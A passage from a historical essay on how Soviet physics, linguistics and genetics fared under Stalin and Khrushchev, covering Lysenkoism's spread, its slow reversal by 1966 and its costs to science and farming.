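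The conflict was mainly about institutions. Physicists at Moscow University complained that Academy physicists monopolized journals, money and privileges, and the academicians accused the university of protecting poor science. An organizing committee met 41 times in three months, and the university's supporters spoke at least three times as often as their opponents. By mid-March the committee had booked a hall, printed invitations and approved nearly all the speeches in advance.

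The draft resolution for the physics conference accused Lev Landau and Abram Ioffe of bowing to the West and Petr Kapitsa of "cosmopolitanism", a charge of disloyalty that the authorities were then using mainly against Jews. It also criticized Iakov Frenkel and Moisei Markov for spreading the idealist parts of physical theories. But nobody on the organizing committee had called quantum mechanics itself idealist, and the critics largely spared the people working on the bomb. If the conference had taken place, it would probably have changed who ran Soviet physics without banning any theory.

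The conference planned for 21 March did not take place. Most popular accounts say the atomic bomb project saved Soviet physics. In one version, Lavrenty Beria, the Politburo member in charge of the project, suggested a purge of relativity and quantum mechanics to Igor Kurchatov, its scientific director. Kurchatov replied that the bomb depended on both theories, and Beria told Stalin. In another version, Kurchatov warned Stalin himself. The American Spectator's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1995), a review of the historian David Holloway's book of that name, repeats a story in which Stalin called off the conference and told Beria, "Leave them in peace."

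These stories come from recollections that disagree about who spoke to whom, and no known document from 1949 supports them. Kojevnikov instead attributes the cancellation to a quiet intrigue by Shepilov and possibly Vavilov. On 2 April Kaftanov proposed 10 May as a new date in a letter. Vavilov had signed the earlier letters but not this one. On 9 April Dmitrii Shepilov, the head of the propaganda department, advised the Secretariat to postpone the conference, saying the organizers had not prepared it properly. He did not suggest another date. The Secretariat accepted his advice, and by October an official was filing related papers with a note that the meeting had been cancelled.

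In *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism*, Vizgin (1999) argues the opposite, that physicists used the bomb as a shield throughout the 1940s and 1950s and that it saved them from what had happened to biology. Nuclear physics relied on both disputed theories, as did the particle accelerators used to study the nucleus. Borinskaya and colleagues also credit the military value of nuclear research.

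The documents show how officials cancelled the conference, but not Shepilov's motives. The lack of a written order from Stalin is only weak evidence that he stayed out of it, because he sometimes gave instructions orally, as he had to Lysenko before the August session. The bomb could also have protected physicists without Kurchatov intervening, since every official knew how much the project mattered, and the university's physicists were already careful not to attack people who worked on it. So Vizgin is probably right about the bomb's general influence, and Kojevnikov is right to distrust the anecdotes.

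A reviewer of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books adds that physics escaped the fate of genetics because it had brave and energetic leaders, such as Frenkel, Ioffe and Igor Tamm, and no ambitious charlatan like Lysenko. Courage can't be the whole explanation, because the geneticists Nikolai Vavilov and Iosif Rapoport were also brave. The absence of a Lysenko is more convincing. The critics of relativity had philosophical objections but no good physical arguments, and they could not offer Stalin a cheaper or quicker bomb based on a different physics.

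### How the bomb project found its errors

The bomb project answered to one man, Beria, and worked in secret. Its scientists could not publish criticisms of one another or take their doubts to a rival ministry. The project lacked most of the means of correcting errors that Soviet scientists had in the 1920s. But Stalin wanted a bomb that worked, so he had reason to want to hear about mistakes.

The main check was the nuclear test of August 1949. Everyone present could tell within seconds whether the device had worked. Foreigners could tell too, because the United States had urgently built a system for detecting a Soviet test from a distance, which was ready just in time (Holloway, 1996). The Soviet government announced nothing until President Truman had made the test public. Lysenko could report imaginary successes for years, but a false report of a nuclear explosion would have been hard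 to keep up even within the project.

The project also had a design that was known to work. According to the reference site Nuclear Weapon Archive, Beria insisted on an exact copy of the American design, which the United States had tested in July 1945 and used on Nagasaki. The Soviet team was therefore testing its materials and workmanship. If a new design had failed, the team would first have had to find out whether the theory or the manufacture was at fault.

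Istvan Hargittai writes that only the leaders of the Soviet bomb project knew that the information came from spies. The scientists received instructions about which solutions to work out, and they found it frustrating that they could not use their own ideas. But the secrecy helped the leaders check results, because when a scientist who had not seen the American figure calculated the same value, that was good evidence that both were right. The bomb project kept up this secret, one-sided contact with Western science in years when most Soviet biologists were losing theirs.

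The hydrogen bomb depended less on spies and more on Soviet physicists' own ideas, so the project needed other ways to check their work. In 1948 its leaders asked a group under Tamm to examine the calculations of a group led by Iakov Zel'dovich. Andrei Sakharov, a junior member of Tamm's group, soon proposed a different design, which the Soviet Union tested successfully in August 1953. Zel'dovich's original design turned out not to work. In 1955 the government founded a second weapons laboratory in the Urals to compete with the first. These groups all answered to the same government, but each could gain by finding a flaw in another's work, whereas in biology Stalin had rewarded one side for eliminating the other.

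Farming gives much less clear results. Suppose a new method raises the national grain yield by 10%, and the weather makes the yield vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 25%. If a ruler looks only at harvest totals and compares the average of *n* years before the change with the average of *n* years after it, the standard error of the difference is 25 × √(2/*n*) percentage points. For the gain of 10 points to be twice the standard error, *n* has to be 50, so the ruler would need a century of harvests. A few pairs of neighbouring plots, which share the same weather, would have been enough, so the feedback was slow partly because Lysenko refused to run such trials.

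But faster feedback might not have been enough. Stalin had learned within a year that the branched wheat yielded poorly, and he blamed the sites where it was grown. He could have blamed a failed bomb on saboteurs, and people in the project must have feared that he would, but he would still not have had a bomb. The country always had some harvest, and nobody could see how much larger it would have been with better methods.

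The bomb project shows that research under one authority can catch its errors when the authority needs the right answer and can recognize a wrong one. Its task was easier than the breeders' in one respect, because in 1949 it was reproducing a weapon that already existed. Its success therefore does not show that secrecy, fear and a single boss would have worked for open-ended research.

### Stalin against Marr

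Linguistics had its own version of Lysenko much earlier. Nikolai Marr knew many languages and did important early work on those of the Caucasus. These languages did not fit easily into the usual system of language families, and in 1923 he rejected that system altogether.

Comparative linguists build language families by looking for regular sound correspondences. Latin *pater*, *piscis* and *pes*, for example, match English *father*, *fish* and *foot*. A single match of *p* with *f* might be a coincidence, but a long list suggests that the two languages had a common ancestor. A proposed family loses its support if nobody can find such patterns.

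In his "new doctrine on language", Marr claimed that languages began in great variety and were merging towards a single language of the future, passing through stages that matched the development of society. He came to derive every word from four original syllables, *sal*, *ber*, *yon* and *rosh*. He had few rules about how they could change, so he could trace almost any word back to them, and it is hard to see what evidence could have refuted him.

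Marr held that the stages of language followed the stages of society, so he could present his theory as Marxist and the comparative method as bourgeois. His school won a monopoly around 1930. After Marr died in 1934, his successor, Ivan Meshchaninov, ran the field fairly gently, and linguists could do other kinds of research as long as they declared loyalty to Marr.

The August session ended this compromise. In October 1948 linguists met in Leningrad, where even the titles of the two main speeches copied Lysenko's. In the first, Meshchaninov likened the comparative method to genetics and called both racist. In the second, Fedot Filin demanded that open and hidden opponents of Marr be exposed. The best-known target was Viktor Vinogradov, a specialist in Russian who had to criticize himself repeatedly and resigned as dean at Moscow University. By 1949 the ministry had changed the curriculum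 and the Academy had changed its research plans. A few linguists lost their jobs, and many more renounced their views.

By early 1950 almost the only open opponents of Marr's theory left were in Georgia and Armenia. Georgia's party leaders supported one of them, Arnold Chikobava. They introduced him to Stalin, himself a Georgian, when they presented Stalin with a new Georgian dictionary on 10 April. Chikobava had argued that the theory was racist because it ranked Indo-European languages above Georgian. Stalin asked him to write down his views and met him twice more to discuss the draft.

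*Pravda* published Chikobava's article on 9 May and invited replies. Marr's supporters probably sent most of the 200 or more letters that followed, but the newspaper carefully balanced the articles it published between the two sides and people in the middle. Every Tuesday for six weeks, ordinary readers received a page or more of technical linguistics without knowing why it mattered.

On 20 June Stalin published an article. He admitted he was no expert on linguistics but claimed authority over Marxism in the social sciences. Marr had treated language as part of the "superstructure", the Marxist term for the politics, law and culture that rest on a society's economy. Stalin replied that a language serves all classes and does not change with the economic system. Russian, for instance, had remained essentially the same after the revolution. Kojevnikov describes Stalin's linguistic arguments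 as trivial but surprisingly competent. Stalin also accused Marr's school of running a police regime and wrote that no science could flourish "without a battle of opinions, without freedom of criticism".

After the article, Soviet linguists could use the comparative method again, and Vinogradov became director of a merged institute. Meshchaninov, Filin and another leading supporter of Marr lost their administrative posts but continued to work as scholars, a far milder outcome than in biology.

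However, the article did not restore linguists' ability to correct errors like Marr's themselves. The discussion in *Pravda* continued for a few weeks, but contributors now praised and applied what Stalin had written. Over the next two years linguists produced dozens of books and hundreds of articles about "Stalin's doctrine on language". If Stalin had made a serious mistake, nobody could safely have pointed it out. Linguists had to wait until Khrushchev's time to pursue structuralism, which studies a language as a system of related parts and which Marr's followers had also attacked.

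The correction also depended on luck. Marr's monopoly lasted about 20 years, and it ended when regional party leaders brought Chikobava, one of its opponents, to see Stalin, who was willing to listen. The geneticists' arguments in their postwar letters to the Central Committee were at least as good as Chikobava's, but Stalin had already taken Lysenko's side.

Stalin's call for free criticism had some effect on biology. Pollock (2009), in *From Partiinost' to Nauchnost' and Not Quite Back Again*, connects it with a wider change in Soviet ideology, from "party-mindedness" towards scientific truthfulness. He finds harsh criticism of Lysenko inside the Central Committee in the last years of Stalin's life. He also quotes the historian Yuri Slezkine, who noted a contradiction in the linguistics articles, where Stalin still acted as an infallible judge but now said that his decisions depended on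 disputes among scholars.

In 1951 Prezent lost all his posts and the party expelled him. Pollock sees this as part of the campaign against "cosmopolitans", and Prezent was Jewish, so it was probably not a victory for genetics. A stronger sign that Lysenko's position was weakening came in late 1952, when the *Botanical Journal* published articles by Nikolai Turbin and N. D. Ivanov against his theory of how species arise. Turbin had taken over the genetics department at Leningrad University in 1948 after the authorities dismissed its head, so even someone who had gained from the August session now felt able to criticize Lysenko. Yet the articles concerned only the origin of species, and genetics was still banned when Stalin died in March 1953.

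### The same doctrine in other countries

After 1948 almost all the socialist countries added Michurinist biology to the curriculum, using textbooks that were either Soviet or written by local followers of Lysenko. Bulgaria began to persecute Mendelian geneticists, and China soon did the same. The table summarizes what happened in the countries that Borinskaya and colleagues describe.

| Country | Reception of Michurinist biology |
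|---|---|
| East Germany | Almost no support among researchers |
| Hungary | Criticism and efforts to undo the damage from 1953 |
| Poland | The authorities imposed it, but articles promoting it disappeared from the press after 1956 |
| Czechoslovakia | Most biologists rejected it by the late 1950s |
| China | Persecution of geneticists, then official rehabilitation of genetics in 1956 |
| Romania | It held on until the mid-1960s |

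Few biologists in East Germany followed Lysenko, even though the Soviet army occupied the country and its government was Communist. Georg Schneider, who tried to show that axolotls (a kind of salamander) inherit acquired characteristics, was an exception. Hans Stubbe, who ran the country's main institute for research on cultivated plants, had Lysenko's grafting experiments repeated with tomatoes and found no hybrids. Until 1961, East German researchers could also move to West Germany fairly easily, which Soviet geneticists could not do, and a government short of scientists had reason not to drive them out. Their ability to leave reduced the government's power over them, though how much this mattered is uncertain.

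In Czechoslovakia, the biologist Viktor Novák kept trying to reconcile Lysenko's ideas with modern evolutionary theory until he died, long after most of his colleagues had rejected them. By then his position was one of several, as is normal when a mistaken theory survives in science.

China changed course most abruptly. In 1956 Mao Zedong's government announced a policy of letting "a hundred schools of thought contend", and that August geneticists and Michurinists debated at a conference in Qingdao. Genetics regained its official standing. Like Soviet linguists in 1950, Chinese geneticists owed their freedom to a decision by political leaders. Borinskaya and colleagues note that the geneticists soon faced persecution again, this time together with scientists in all other fields.

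Japan and Britain are useful comparisons because Moscow had no power over their universities. Left-wing Japanese scientists admired Michurinist biology as the latest science, others hoped it would help farmers, and postwar resentment of the United States added to its appeal. Japanese specialists discussed Lysenko's ideas seriously until the mid-1950s. In Britain, the geneticists R. A. Fisher, Cyril Darlington and Sydney Harland criticized Lysenko publicly in December 1948. J. B. S. Haldane, who was a Communist, avoided forceful criticism for some time, though he risked neither prison nor his job. Political loyalty can therefore keep a competent critic quiet even without such threats, but unlike Soviet geneticists, Haldane's British colleagues remained free to criticize Lysenko.

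### Control, feedback and the ruler's stake

Three factors might explain why these cases ended so differently: how tightly one authority controlled the field, how quickly that authority could see that an answer was wrong, and what it had to gain or lose from the answer. Control was roughly equal across the Soviet fields, so comparing them is most useful for studying the other two factors.

| Field | What Stalin had at stake | How soon errors would become visible | Situation when Stalin died |
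|---|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Promised harvests, wheat he had chosen himself, and his belief in acquired characteristics | A season or two in a fair trial, decades in national harvests | Still banned |
| Nuclear physics | A working bomb | On the day of the test | Relativity and quantum theory in use |
| Linguistics | No obvious practical interest | Perhaps never outside the field | Standard theory restored |
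| Physiology | No obvious practical interest | Slowly, if at all | A new orthodoxy in place |

The contrast between genetics and the bomb suggests that a ruler's strong interest in results can help or harm a science. Stalin badly needed both grain and a nuclear weapon. He cared little about which theory produced the bomb, but in biology he had committed himself to Lysenko's theory and to Lysenko himself, so poor wheat results reflected badly on his own judgment.

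Physiology and linguistics fit this explanation poorly. In both, Stalin had little practical interest in the answer, errors were hard for outsiders to see, and the party intervened in the summer of 1950. Yet the party's intervention ended an orthodoxy in linguistics and imposed one in physiology. The most likely reason is that Chikobava persuaded Stalin about linguistics and Yuri Zhdanov persuaded him about physiology. If so, the three factors affect how likely an error is to last, but under one ruler the outcome also depends heavily on who gets to speak to him.

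Comparing countries gives better evidence about control. Lysenkoism did badly in East Germany, where scientists could leave, and faded in Japan without a ban. But it lasted much longer in Romania than in Poland, although the two countries had similar political systems. The strength of control in each country would have to be measured separately from the outcome. Otherwise the argument is circular, because Romania's control would be judged strong on the grounds that Lysenkoism survived there.

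There are also far too few cases to separate three factors from everything else that varied, such as the skill of the scientists and the rivalries between their institutions. Suppose someone considers ten irrelevant explanations for the outcomes in the four Soviet fields, and a coin toss decides whether each explanation predicts a good or bad outcome in each field. Each explanation has a (½)⁴, or 1 in 16, chance of matching all four outcomes. The chance that at least one of the ten matches is 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%.

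The other countries add less evidence than they seem to, because their histories were connected. Hungarian criticism began in the year Stalin died, and the changes in Poland and China came in 1956, the year Khrushchev denounced him. All three may be effects of the same events in Moscow.

The best-known cases are unusual. Kojevnikov found that many of the dozens of discussions between 1947 and 1952 had little effect on research, and that some merely confirmed the existing leaders in their posts. At a 1951 meeting on the origin of the planets, scholars argued in an almost academic style and no politicians took part. Any estimate of how often control by one authority ruined a science would have to include meetings like these.

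## The slow return of genetics and the cost of the delay, 1953 to 1966

Within two years of Stalin's death, biologists had published a great deal of evidence against Lysenko's doctrine. Lysenko still kept his influence until October 1964, because Nikita Khrushchev came to trust him on farming and Lysenko's supporters held most of the senior posts in biology. Meanwhile, geneticists resumed their work by finding other patrons, above all the physicists of the nuclear programme.

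### What critics could print

The *Botanical Journal* published 20 critical articles in 1953 alone. The cell biologist Vladimir Aleksandrov, who took part in this criticism, describes it in his memoir *Difficult Years of Soviet Biology* (1993). He collected Lysenkoist publications much as he had earlier collected the scientific works of the mentally ill.

Olga Lepeshinskaia's claim that cells form from unstructured living matter was one of the first to be refuted. She had reported that the nucleus of a sturgeon egg disappears as the egg develops and later forms again. In 1953 T. I. Faleeva showed that Lepeshinskaia had missed the nucleus because she examined too few slices of the egg. The egg is so large that researchers have to cut it into more than 200 slices to view it under a microscope, and the nucleus appears in only one or two of them. In the same year V. N. Orekhovich and co-workers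 re-examined a report that cell-free blood plasma could make proteins, and found that bacteria contaminating the plasma were making them.

The tests were good, but Aleksandrov resented the time they took, because any competent biologist already knew the answers. The experiments were needed to persuade officials and students who had learned biology from Lepeshinskaia's followers.

For a while the party press also criticized Lysenko. In March 1954 *Pravda* printed a letter from the Moscow botanist S. S. Stankov about a doctoral thesis by V. S. Dmitriev, from Lysenko's institute. Dmitriev argued that crops produce their own weeds, with rye producing brome grass and oats producing wild oats. The state commission that awarded degrees had rejected the thesis, then accepted it after Lysenko intervened. After the letter appeared, the commission withdrew its approval.

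Biologists took this as a sign that the party had turned against Lysenko, but Khrushchev had approved the letter for a private reason. Dmitriev had been in charge of farm planning for the whole country when Khrushchev ran Ukraine, and the two had quarrelled. Khrushchev dismissed Dmitriev on coming to power, Lysenko took him in, and Khrushchev was glad of the chance to embarrass Dmitriev. The commission reached the right decision on the thesis, but Khrushchev's view of Lysenko's biology had not changed.

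### The Letter of Three Hundred

Scientists had been writing to the leadership for years. In 1954 the geneticist Vladimir Efroimson wrote to the prosecutor general from a labour camp, offering to testify about nationwide damage to agriculture rather than asking for a review of his own sentence. After his release in 1955 he handed over a 140-page manuscript on the harm Lysenko had done, and the prosecutor's office replied that it saw no crime. The entomologist Aleksandr Liubishchev sent chapter after chapter of a book on Lysenko's monopoly to the Central Committee. V. P. Orlov, an official there, replied in 1957 that the party and science were inseparable. Orlov was honest and worried about the state of farming, and Liubishchev gradually changed his mind over 15 years of letters, but Orlov was too junior to change policy.

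In 1955 Daniil Lebedev of the Botanical Institute in Leningrad suggested a collective letter. Soviet citizens often signed collective letters in support of the government, but a joint letter of criticism was dangerous because it suggested an organized opposition. Lebedev, Aleksandrov and the geneticist Iurii Olenov wrote a 21-page indictment dated 11 October and addressed it to the Presidium of the Central Committee, as the Politburo was then called.

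The authors chose arguments that would matter to politicians. They wrote that hybrid maize had earned American farmers enough in a few years to cover the cost of developing the atomic bomb, and that Lysenko's followers had shut down Soviet work on the same method. They also made six demands:

1. The leadership should state publicly that Lysenko's speech of August 1948 expressed his own views and was not a party directive.
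2. Genetics, cell biology and modern Darwinism should return to research, breeding and teaching.
3. The state should train enough specialists in these fields to catch up with other countries.
4. The Agricultural Academy should get new leaders and govern itself collectively.
5. The Academy of Sciences should replace the heads of its biology division and its Institute of Genetics.
6. Biological journals and the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* should get new editors.

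The organizers first asked Pavel Baranov, the director of the Botanical Institute and a party member, to sign because others would feel safer signing below his name. Aleksandrov mentions an academician who firmly refused to sign a similar paper in the early 1960s. A few days later someone brought it to him again by mistake, now with two famous names on it, and he signed without a word. Few people refused in 1955, and some who signed had recently been promoting Lysenko's doctrine.

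The biologists' letter had 297 signatures. Another 24 physicists, chemists and other scientists, including Petr Kapitsa, Lev Landau, Igor Tamm and Andrei Sakharov, signed a short statement of support, and 13 mathematicians sent a letter of their own. These additional signatures probably explain why Borinskaya and colleagues count more than 300 signatories, including physicists.

Khrushchev reportedly called the letter outrageous, but nobody was arrested for it. Aleksandrov reckoned that it made a difference on only two of the six demands. Lysenko left the presidency of the Agricultural Academy in 1956, but Pavel Lobanov, the official who had chaired the August session, succeeded him. The more useful change was at the Academy of Sciences, where the biochemist Vladimir Engelgardt replaced Aleksandr Oparin as head of biology. Engelgardt had never collaborated with Lysenko, and several of the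 new laboratories described below would have been much harder to set up under Oparin.

### Khrushchev at Lenin Hills

Lysenko had already won Khrushchev over by then. In the summer of 1954 he showed Khrushchev round Gorki Leninskie (Lenin Hills), the Agricultural Academy's experimental farm near Moscow. Khrushchev saw fine crops on fields treated with a mixture of manure and mineral fertilizer. Lysenko theorized that fertilizer feeds soil microbes, which then feed the plants. Khrushchev described the visit in speeches for years. In March 1957 he told farm workers that few scientists understood the land as Lysenko did and that Lysenko would not let them down.

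A tour of fields chosen by the host is weak evidence, and in January 1957 a panel of 12 soil scientists and agricultural chemists at the Agricultural Academy found that the fertilizer method had no scientific basis. That April Khrushchev read their resolution aloud at a meeting in Gorky, condemned it and named all 12. The head of the party had received an accurate report and used it to identify people to reprimand.

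Lysenko's promises also suited the government's budget. In *Against the Lysenkoites' Hegemony*, Hiroshi Ichikawa attributes Khrushchev's support to the crisis in Soviet agriculture and the low cost of Lysenko's methods. Khrushchev's son-in-law, Aleksei Adzhubei, recalled that the physicist Igor Kurchatov once came to the family's country house to plead for the geneticists. Khrushchev greatly valued Kurchatov, but they parted on bad terms. "We need bread, and they breed flies," Khrushchev complained afterwards.

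Lysenko's followers in the universities and institutes were a second obstacle. In 1948 the authorities had ignored the normal rules and removed geneticists within weeks. After 1953 those rules protected the geneticists' replacements, and officials condemned attempts to fire them as "revanchism". Many of the replacements could not have kept their posts in a normal biology department, so they had a strong reason to defend the doctrine whether or not they believed it.

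In 1961 Lysenko became president of the Agricultural Academy again. The next year he gave up the post to Mikhail Olshansky, a loyal supporter who had been minister of agriculture. Khrushchev visited Gorki Leninskie a second time in July 1962, bringing members of the party Presidium, and *Pravda* reported his enthusiasm the next day.

### Genetics under the physicists' roof

Because geneticists could not get their old posts back, they looked for new ones. They had a strong argument for being hired. Muller had shown in 1927 that radiation causes mutations, and the nuclear powers were now testing hydrogen bombs. A government that wanted to know how fallout or a reactor accident would affect people's children needed geneticists, because biologists who denied that genes exist could not even pose the question properly.

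On 22 June 1956 the Academy of Sciences approved a laboratory of radiation genetics in its Institute of Biophysics, headed by Nikolai Dubinin. His earlier plans for an institute had failed in 1948, and it had taken him three years to get the laboratory approved. He hired geneticists who had been out of work or working in other fields since the August session. Iosif Rapoport, who had refused to recant, got a job at the Institute of Chemical Physics under the Nobel laureate Nikolai Semenov.

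Ichikawa found in the minutes of the Academy's Presidium that physicists were growing impatient for change in biology. In October 1956 Tamm, Kapitsa and three others proposed postponing the election of the Academy's president because the only candidate, the incumbent Aleksandr Nesmeianov, had no plan for radical change in the field. The Presidium refused. The following March Kapitsa told it that a future war "would be decided by biologists, by no one else," because only they could say what its consequences would be. The Academy then founded an Institute of Radiation and Physical-Chemical Biology under Engelgardt. Its real field was molecular biology, which explains heredity by the structure of large molecules such as DNA, but its founders thought it safer to leave the term out of the name.

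In April 1957 Lysenko wrote to Nesmeianov that outsiders were doing radiation work that belonged in his own Institute of Genetics, and demanded the removal of their "fictitious leaders".

The bomb had probably helped to protect physicists in the earlier dispute over relativity and quantum mechanics. Now they could extend that protection to geneticists. They understood enough biology to see that Lysenko was wrong, they did not depend on him, and the government could not easily do without them.

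### The institute in Novosibirsk

The boldest of these projects began in 1957, when the Academy started building a science town near Novosibirsk, 2,800 km east of Moscow, under the mathematician Mikhail Lavrentev. Kurchatov persuaded him to include a genetics institute among the first ten, according to Science First Hand's *The Weissmanist–Morganist Stronghold in Siberia*, the recollections of a biologist who arrived as a graduate in May 1958. Lavrentev named it the Institute of Cytology and Genetics, putting "cytology" first, a word few officials knew. Dubinin became its director.

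The new institute recruited people whom the August session had scattered. Iulii Kerkis, once a researcher in Vavilov's institute, had been managing a state farm, and Zoia Nikoro had been earning a living as a pianist. By the start of 1959 the institute had 112 staff, although some were still working in Moscow and Kharkov.

In January 1959 a party commission that included Olshansky and Lysenko's deputy Nikolai Nuzhdin inspected the institute. According to the stenographic record, which Ichikawa quotes, the visitors complained that the institute followed only one approach to biology and said that a science should not depend on a single direction. Lysenko's side had spent a decade violating this reasonable principle. In practice the visitors wanted posts in the institute for their own people. Lavrentev said he was short of space and asked whether there might be more than one way to get more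 sugar out of a beet. He did not defend the gene. Olshansky eventually conceded that he did not reject any method that brought benefits.

The institute survived, but Dubinin lost the directorship after Khrushchev attacked him before the Central Committee in the summer of 1959. The plaque marking the site of the institute's building disappeared after a visit by Khrushchev, and one for an institute of catalysis took its place. Construction of the genetics institute began in 1960 on a different site.

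The institute's first practical success was with sugar beet. In 1948 Lysenko had mocked geneticists for doubling the chromosomes of crops and getting plants that yielded poorly. The Novosibirsk team also doubled the chromosomes of beets, but then crossed these plants, which had four sets, with ordinary beets, which have two. The offspring had three sets and produced little seed, which does not matter in a crop grown for its root. By 1961 the first such strain was yielding 15% more per hectare. The team also exposed wheat to gamma rays and bred a drought-resistant variety, Novosibirskaya-67, from one of the mutants. Lavrentev later said that this variety alone had paid for the first stage of the science town. Both claims come from people with an interest in the institute's success. The beets took about three years and the wheat considerably longer, so a government that wanted quick results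 still had reason to prefer Lysenko's promises.

### The vote on Nuzhdin and the inquiry at the farm

Full members of the Academy of Sciences held their titles for life and elected new members by secret ballot. In June 1964 the biology division nominated Nuzhdin for full membership. The general assembly usually approved such nominations, but Engelgardt, Tamm and Sakharov spoke against him. Sakharov said that Nuzhdin shared the blame for the backwardness of Soviet biology and for the persecution of genuine scientists. The assembly rejected Nuzhdin by a large majority. Khrushchev was furious and talked of abolishing the Academy.

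At the August session in 1948, speakers had to state their positions aloud to an audience packed with Lysenko's supporters. In 1964 the academicians voted by secret ballot, and most of them were physicists, chemists and other specialists whose careers did not depend on the outcome. But the vote only kept one man out of the Academy and did not remove Lysenko from any of his posts.

Party leaders removed Khrushchev in October 1964, for reasons that went far beyond biology. Lysenko lost his protector and, within months, the directorship of the Institute of Genetics. The Academy then appointed a commission to examine the farm that had impressed Khrushchev.

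The farm's best-known claim was about milk. Khrushchev had told a meeting in Voronezh in April 1957 that Lysenko kept cows, bred from a Jersey bull, whose milk contained 6% fat. Jerseys are small cows that give unusually rich milk, so this was plausible. Lysenko's new claim was that bulls from the herd would pass on this richness in full when farms mated them with ordinary cows, as long as the mothers were well fed.

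Geneticists instead expected the extra fat to halve with each generation bred back to ordinary cows. Suppose that ordinary cows give milk with 3.5% fat and Jerseys 5.5%, and that many genes each add a little. A first cross should give about 4.5%, halfway between the two. If the crossbred bulls mate with ordinary cows, their daughters should give about 4%, and another cross with ordinary cows should bring the figure down to about 3.75%.

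A farm can hide this dilution by choosing which cows to keep. If the fat content of a herd's milk averages 4.5% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, selling the poorer half raises the average to about 4.8%. Keeping only the best quarter raises it to about 5%, even though no cow's milk has changed. The commission of 1965 found that Lysenko's farm had been getting rid of cows with less fat in their milk, and that it had far more feed and equipment than ordinary farms. It also found that milk yield per cow had dropped as the percentage of fat rose.

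This drop matters because a dairy sells fat by weight. A cow giving 6,000 kg of milk at 4% fat produces 240 kg of fat a year, while one giving 4,500 kg at 5% produces 225 kg. A farm manager who bought a bull from Gorki Leninskie for the higher fat percentage could end up with less milk and less butter.

The commission reached its findings by comparing the farm's records with what Lysenko had told the public. This required no new science, and an auditor could have done it in 1957. The difference was that nobody in power now stood to lose from the findings.

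In 1966 the Academy closed Lysenko's old institute and opened an Institute of General Genetics under Dubinin.

### What the delay cost science

Lost training may have done the most harm, and its effects are the hardest to measure. A student who missed genetics in 1950 could still be teaching biology in 1980. Mikhail Lobashev's 1963 genetics textbook was the first in the Soviet Union since the August session, as Borinskaya and colleagues note. For 15 years, most students learned from books like N. I. Feiginson's *Basic Problems of Michurinist Genetics*, of which Moscow University published 10,000 copies in 1955. In it, Feiginson claimed that Lysenko's followers had refuted the chromosome theory. Leningrad University was a partial exception, with a small private course on genetics from the early 1950s and open lectures from 1955.

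The gap in Soviet genetics was especially damaging because it coincided with the rise of molecular biology. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953. In April 1956 Lysenko told an audience in Odessa that heredity was a matter for biologists and that chemists should keep out of it. In December 1957 the biophysicist Gleb Frank told the Academy's Presidium that the country was far behind in many areas of research on the molecular structure of living tissue.

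Lysenko was only partly responsible for this. Frank's complaint was partly about a shortage of work with electron microscopes, and another official reported that the authorities had closed many isotope laboratories for lack of protective clothing and equipment. Soviet industry made poor instruments for everyone. But physicists had obtained what they needed, and leaders in biology who denied that heredity has a chemical basis were unlikely to press for equipment to study it.

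The Soviet Union lost some ideas that its own scientists had first. Aleksandr Serebrovsky proposed controlling insect pests by breeding and releasing insects in which two chromosomes had exchanged pieces, but Soviet authorities disregarded the plan in the turmoil of the 1930s, according to *Lysenko and the Screwworm Fly*. These insects are healthy because they still have a complete set of genes. When they mate with wild insects, their young inherit one normal and one rearranged set, and roughly half of the eggs or sperm that these young produce lack some genes and carry others twice. Many of the next generation therefore die. Other countries later developed related methods, releasing huge numbers of sterilized males to control the screwworm fly, whose maggots eat the flesh of living cattle.

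### What it cost farming

Vernalization was the first of Lysenko's failed methods. Aleksandrov lists many others, including sowing winter wheat in the stubble of the previous crop in Siberia, planting sugar beet in summer in Central Asia, and planting trees in dense clusters, a practice foresters had repeatedly rejected. Farms had to adopt such methods on a vast scale without preliminary trials, and when one failed, Lysenko proposed another.

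Nobody has produced a reliable total, but the figures for single methods indicate the scale. If every farm that used vernalized seed in 1940 had sown an extra 150 kg per hectare to make up for damaged grain, as Burda's account implies, the 14 million hectares would have taken 2.1 million more tons of seed, equal to the whole crop of 2.8 million hectares yielding 750 kg each. The true figure must be lower, since many farms probably reported vernalizing seed without doing it.

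Farms may have lost more from the methods they did not use. The American hybrids of inbred maize that Vavilov had praised in 1939 raised yields by 25 to 30%, which would add at least 500 kg per hectare to a field yielding 2,000 kg. Soviet breeders had begun similar work in the early 1930s, but Lysenko's side stopped it. In January 1955, as Khrushchev launched a campaign to grow maize across the country, the Central Committee ordered farms to switch to hybrid seed within two to three years. Lysenko instead promoted crosses between ordinary varieties, which required no inbreeding and gave little or no benefit.

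Even so, Soviet farming would have been in trouble without Lysenko, for reasons that better maize hybrids would not have changed. Collective farmers earned very little and had few reasons to work hard, the state took grain at low prices, and for decades it put its money into heavy industry.

### Did Lysenko cause famines?

Many popular accounts blame Lysenko for millions of deaths from hunger, and *Human genetics in troubled times and places* says that vernalization led to disastrous crop failures. The claim covers three famines, and the evidence differs for each.

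Borinskaya and colleagues estimate that about six million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33. It followed collectivization, grain seizures, droughts and crop failures. Lysenko, then a rising agronomist in Odessa with no power over national policy, did not cause the famine, though it helped his career. Farms had already begun to vernalize seed on government orders, but even in 1935 they did so on only about 2% of the country's cultivated land. If all those fields had failed, the harvest would have fallen by about 2%.

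The famine of 1946–47 killed about two million people. The war had destroyed farms and killed or disabled much of the rural workforce, a severe drought struck in 1946, and the state kept collecting grain from hungry villages. Lysenko had led the Agricultural Academy for eight years by then, and the country might have had better crop varieties under Vavilov. The ban on genetics, however, came after the famine. Lysenko's influence may have made the harvest somewhat worse, but there is no good evidence that it determined whether people starved.

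The case that Lysenko's ideas contributed to famine is strongest for China, where a famine killed between 15 million and 40 million people from 1959 to 1961. Offord writes in *Stamping Out Science, 1948* that these ideas are widely acknowledged to have contributed, especially Lysenko's belief that plants of one species do not compete. That belief implied that farmers could harvest more from the same land by sowing seed far more thickly, and in 1958 Mao's government made close planting part of its farm programme. But crowded seedlings do compete, so the farms wasted seed and many plants produced little grain.

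The dates and the mechanism both fit the claim that Lysenko's ideas caused the famine in China. But the Chinese government also moved peasants from the fields to build furnaces and dams, abolished private plots, and took grain on the basis of wildly inflated harvest reports. Any of these could turn a poor harvest into a famine, and nobody has convincingly estimated how much of the famine was due to close planting. The government had also officially rehabilitated genetics in 1956, restoring it to universities, but still imposed Lysenko's discredited doctrine on farms. His ideas probably contributed to the famine, but it would very likely have happened without them.

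### Who stayed

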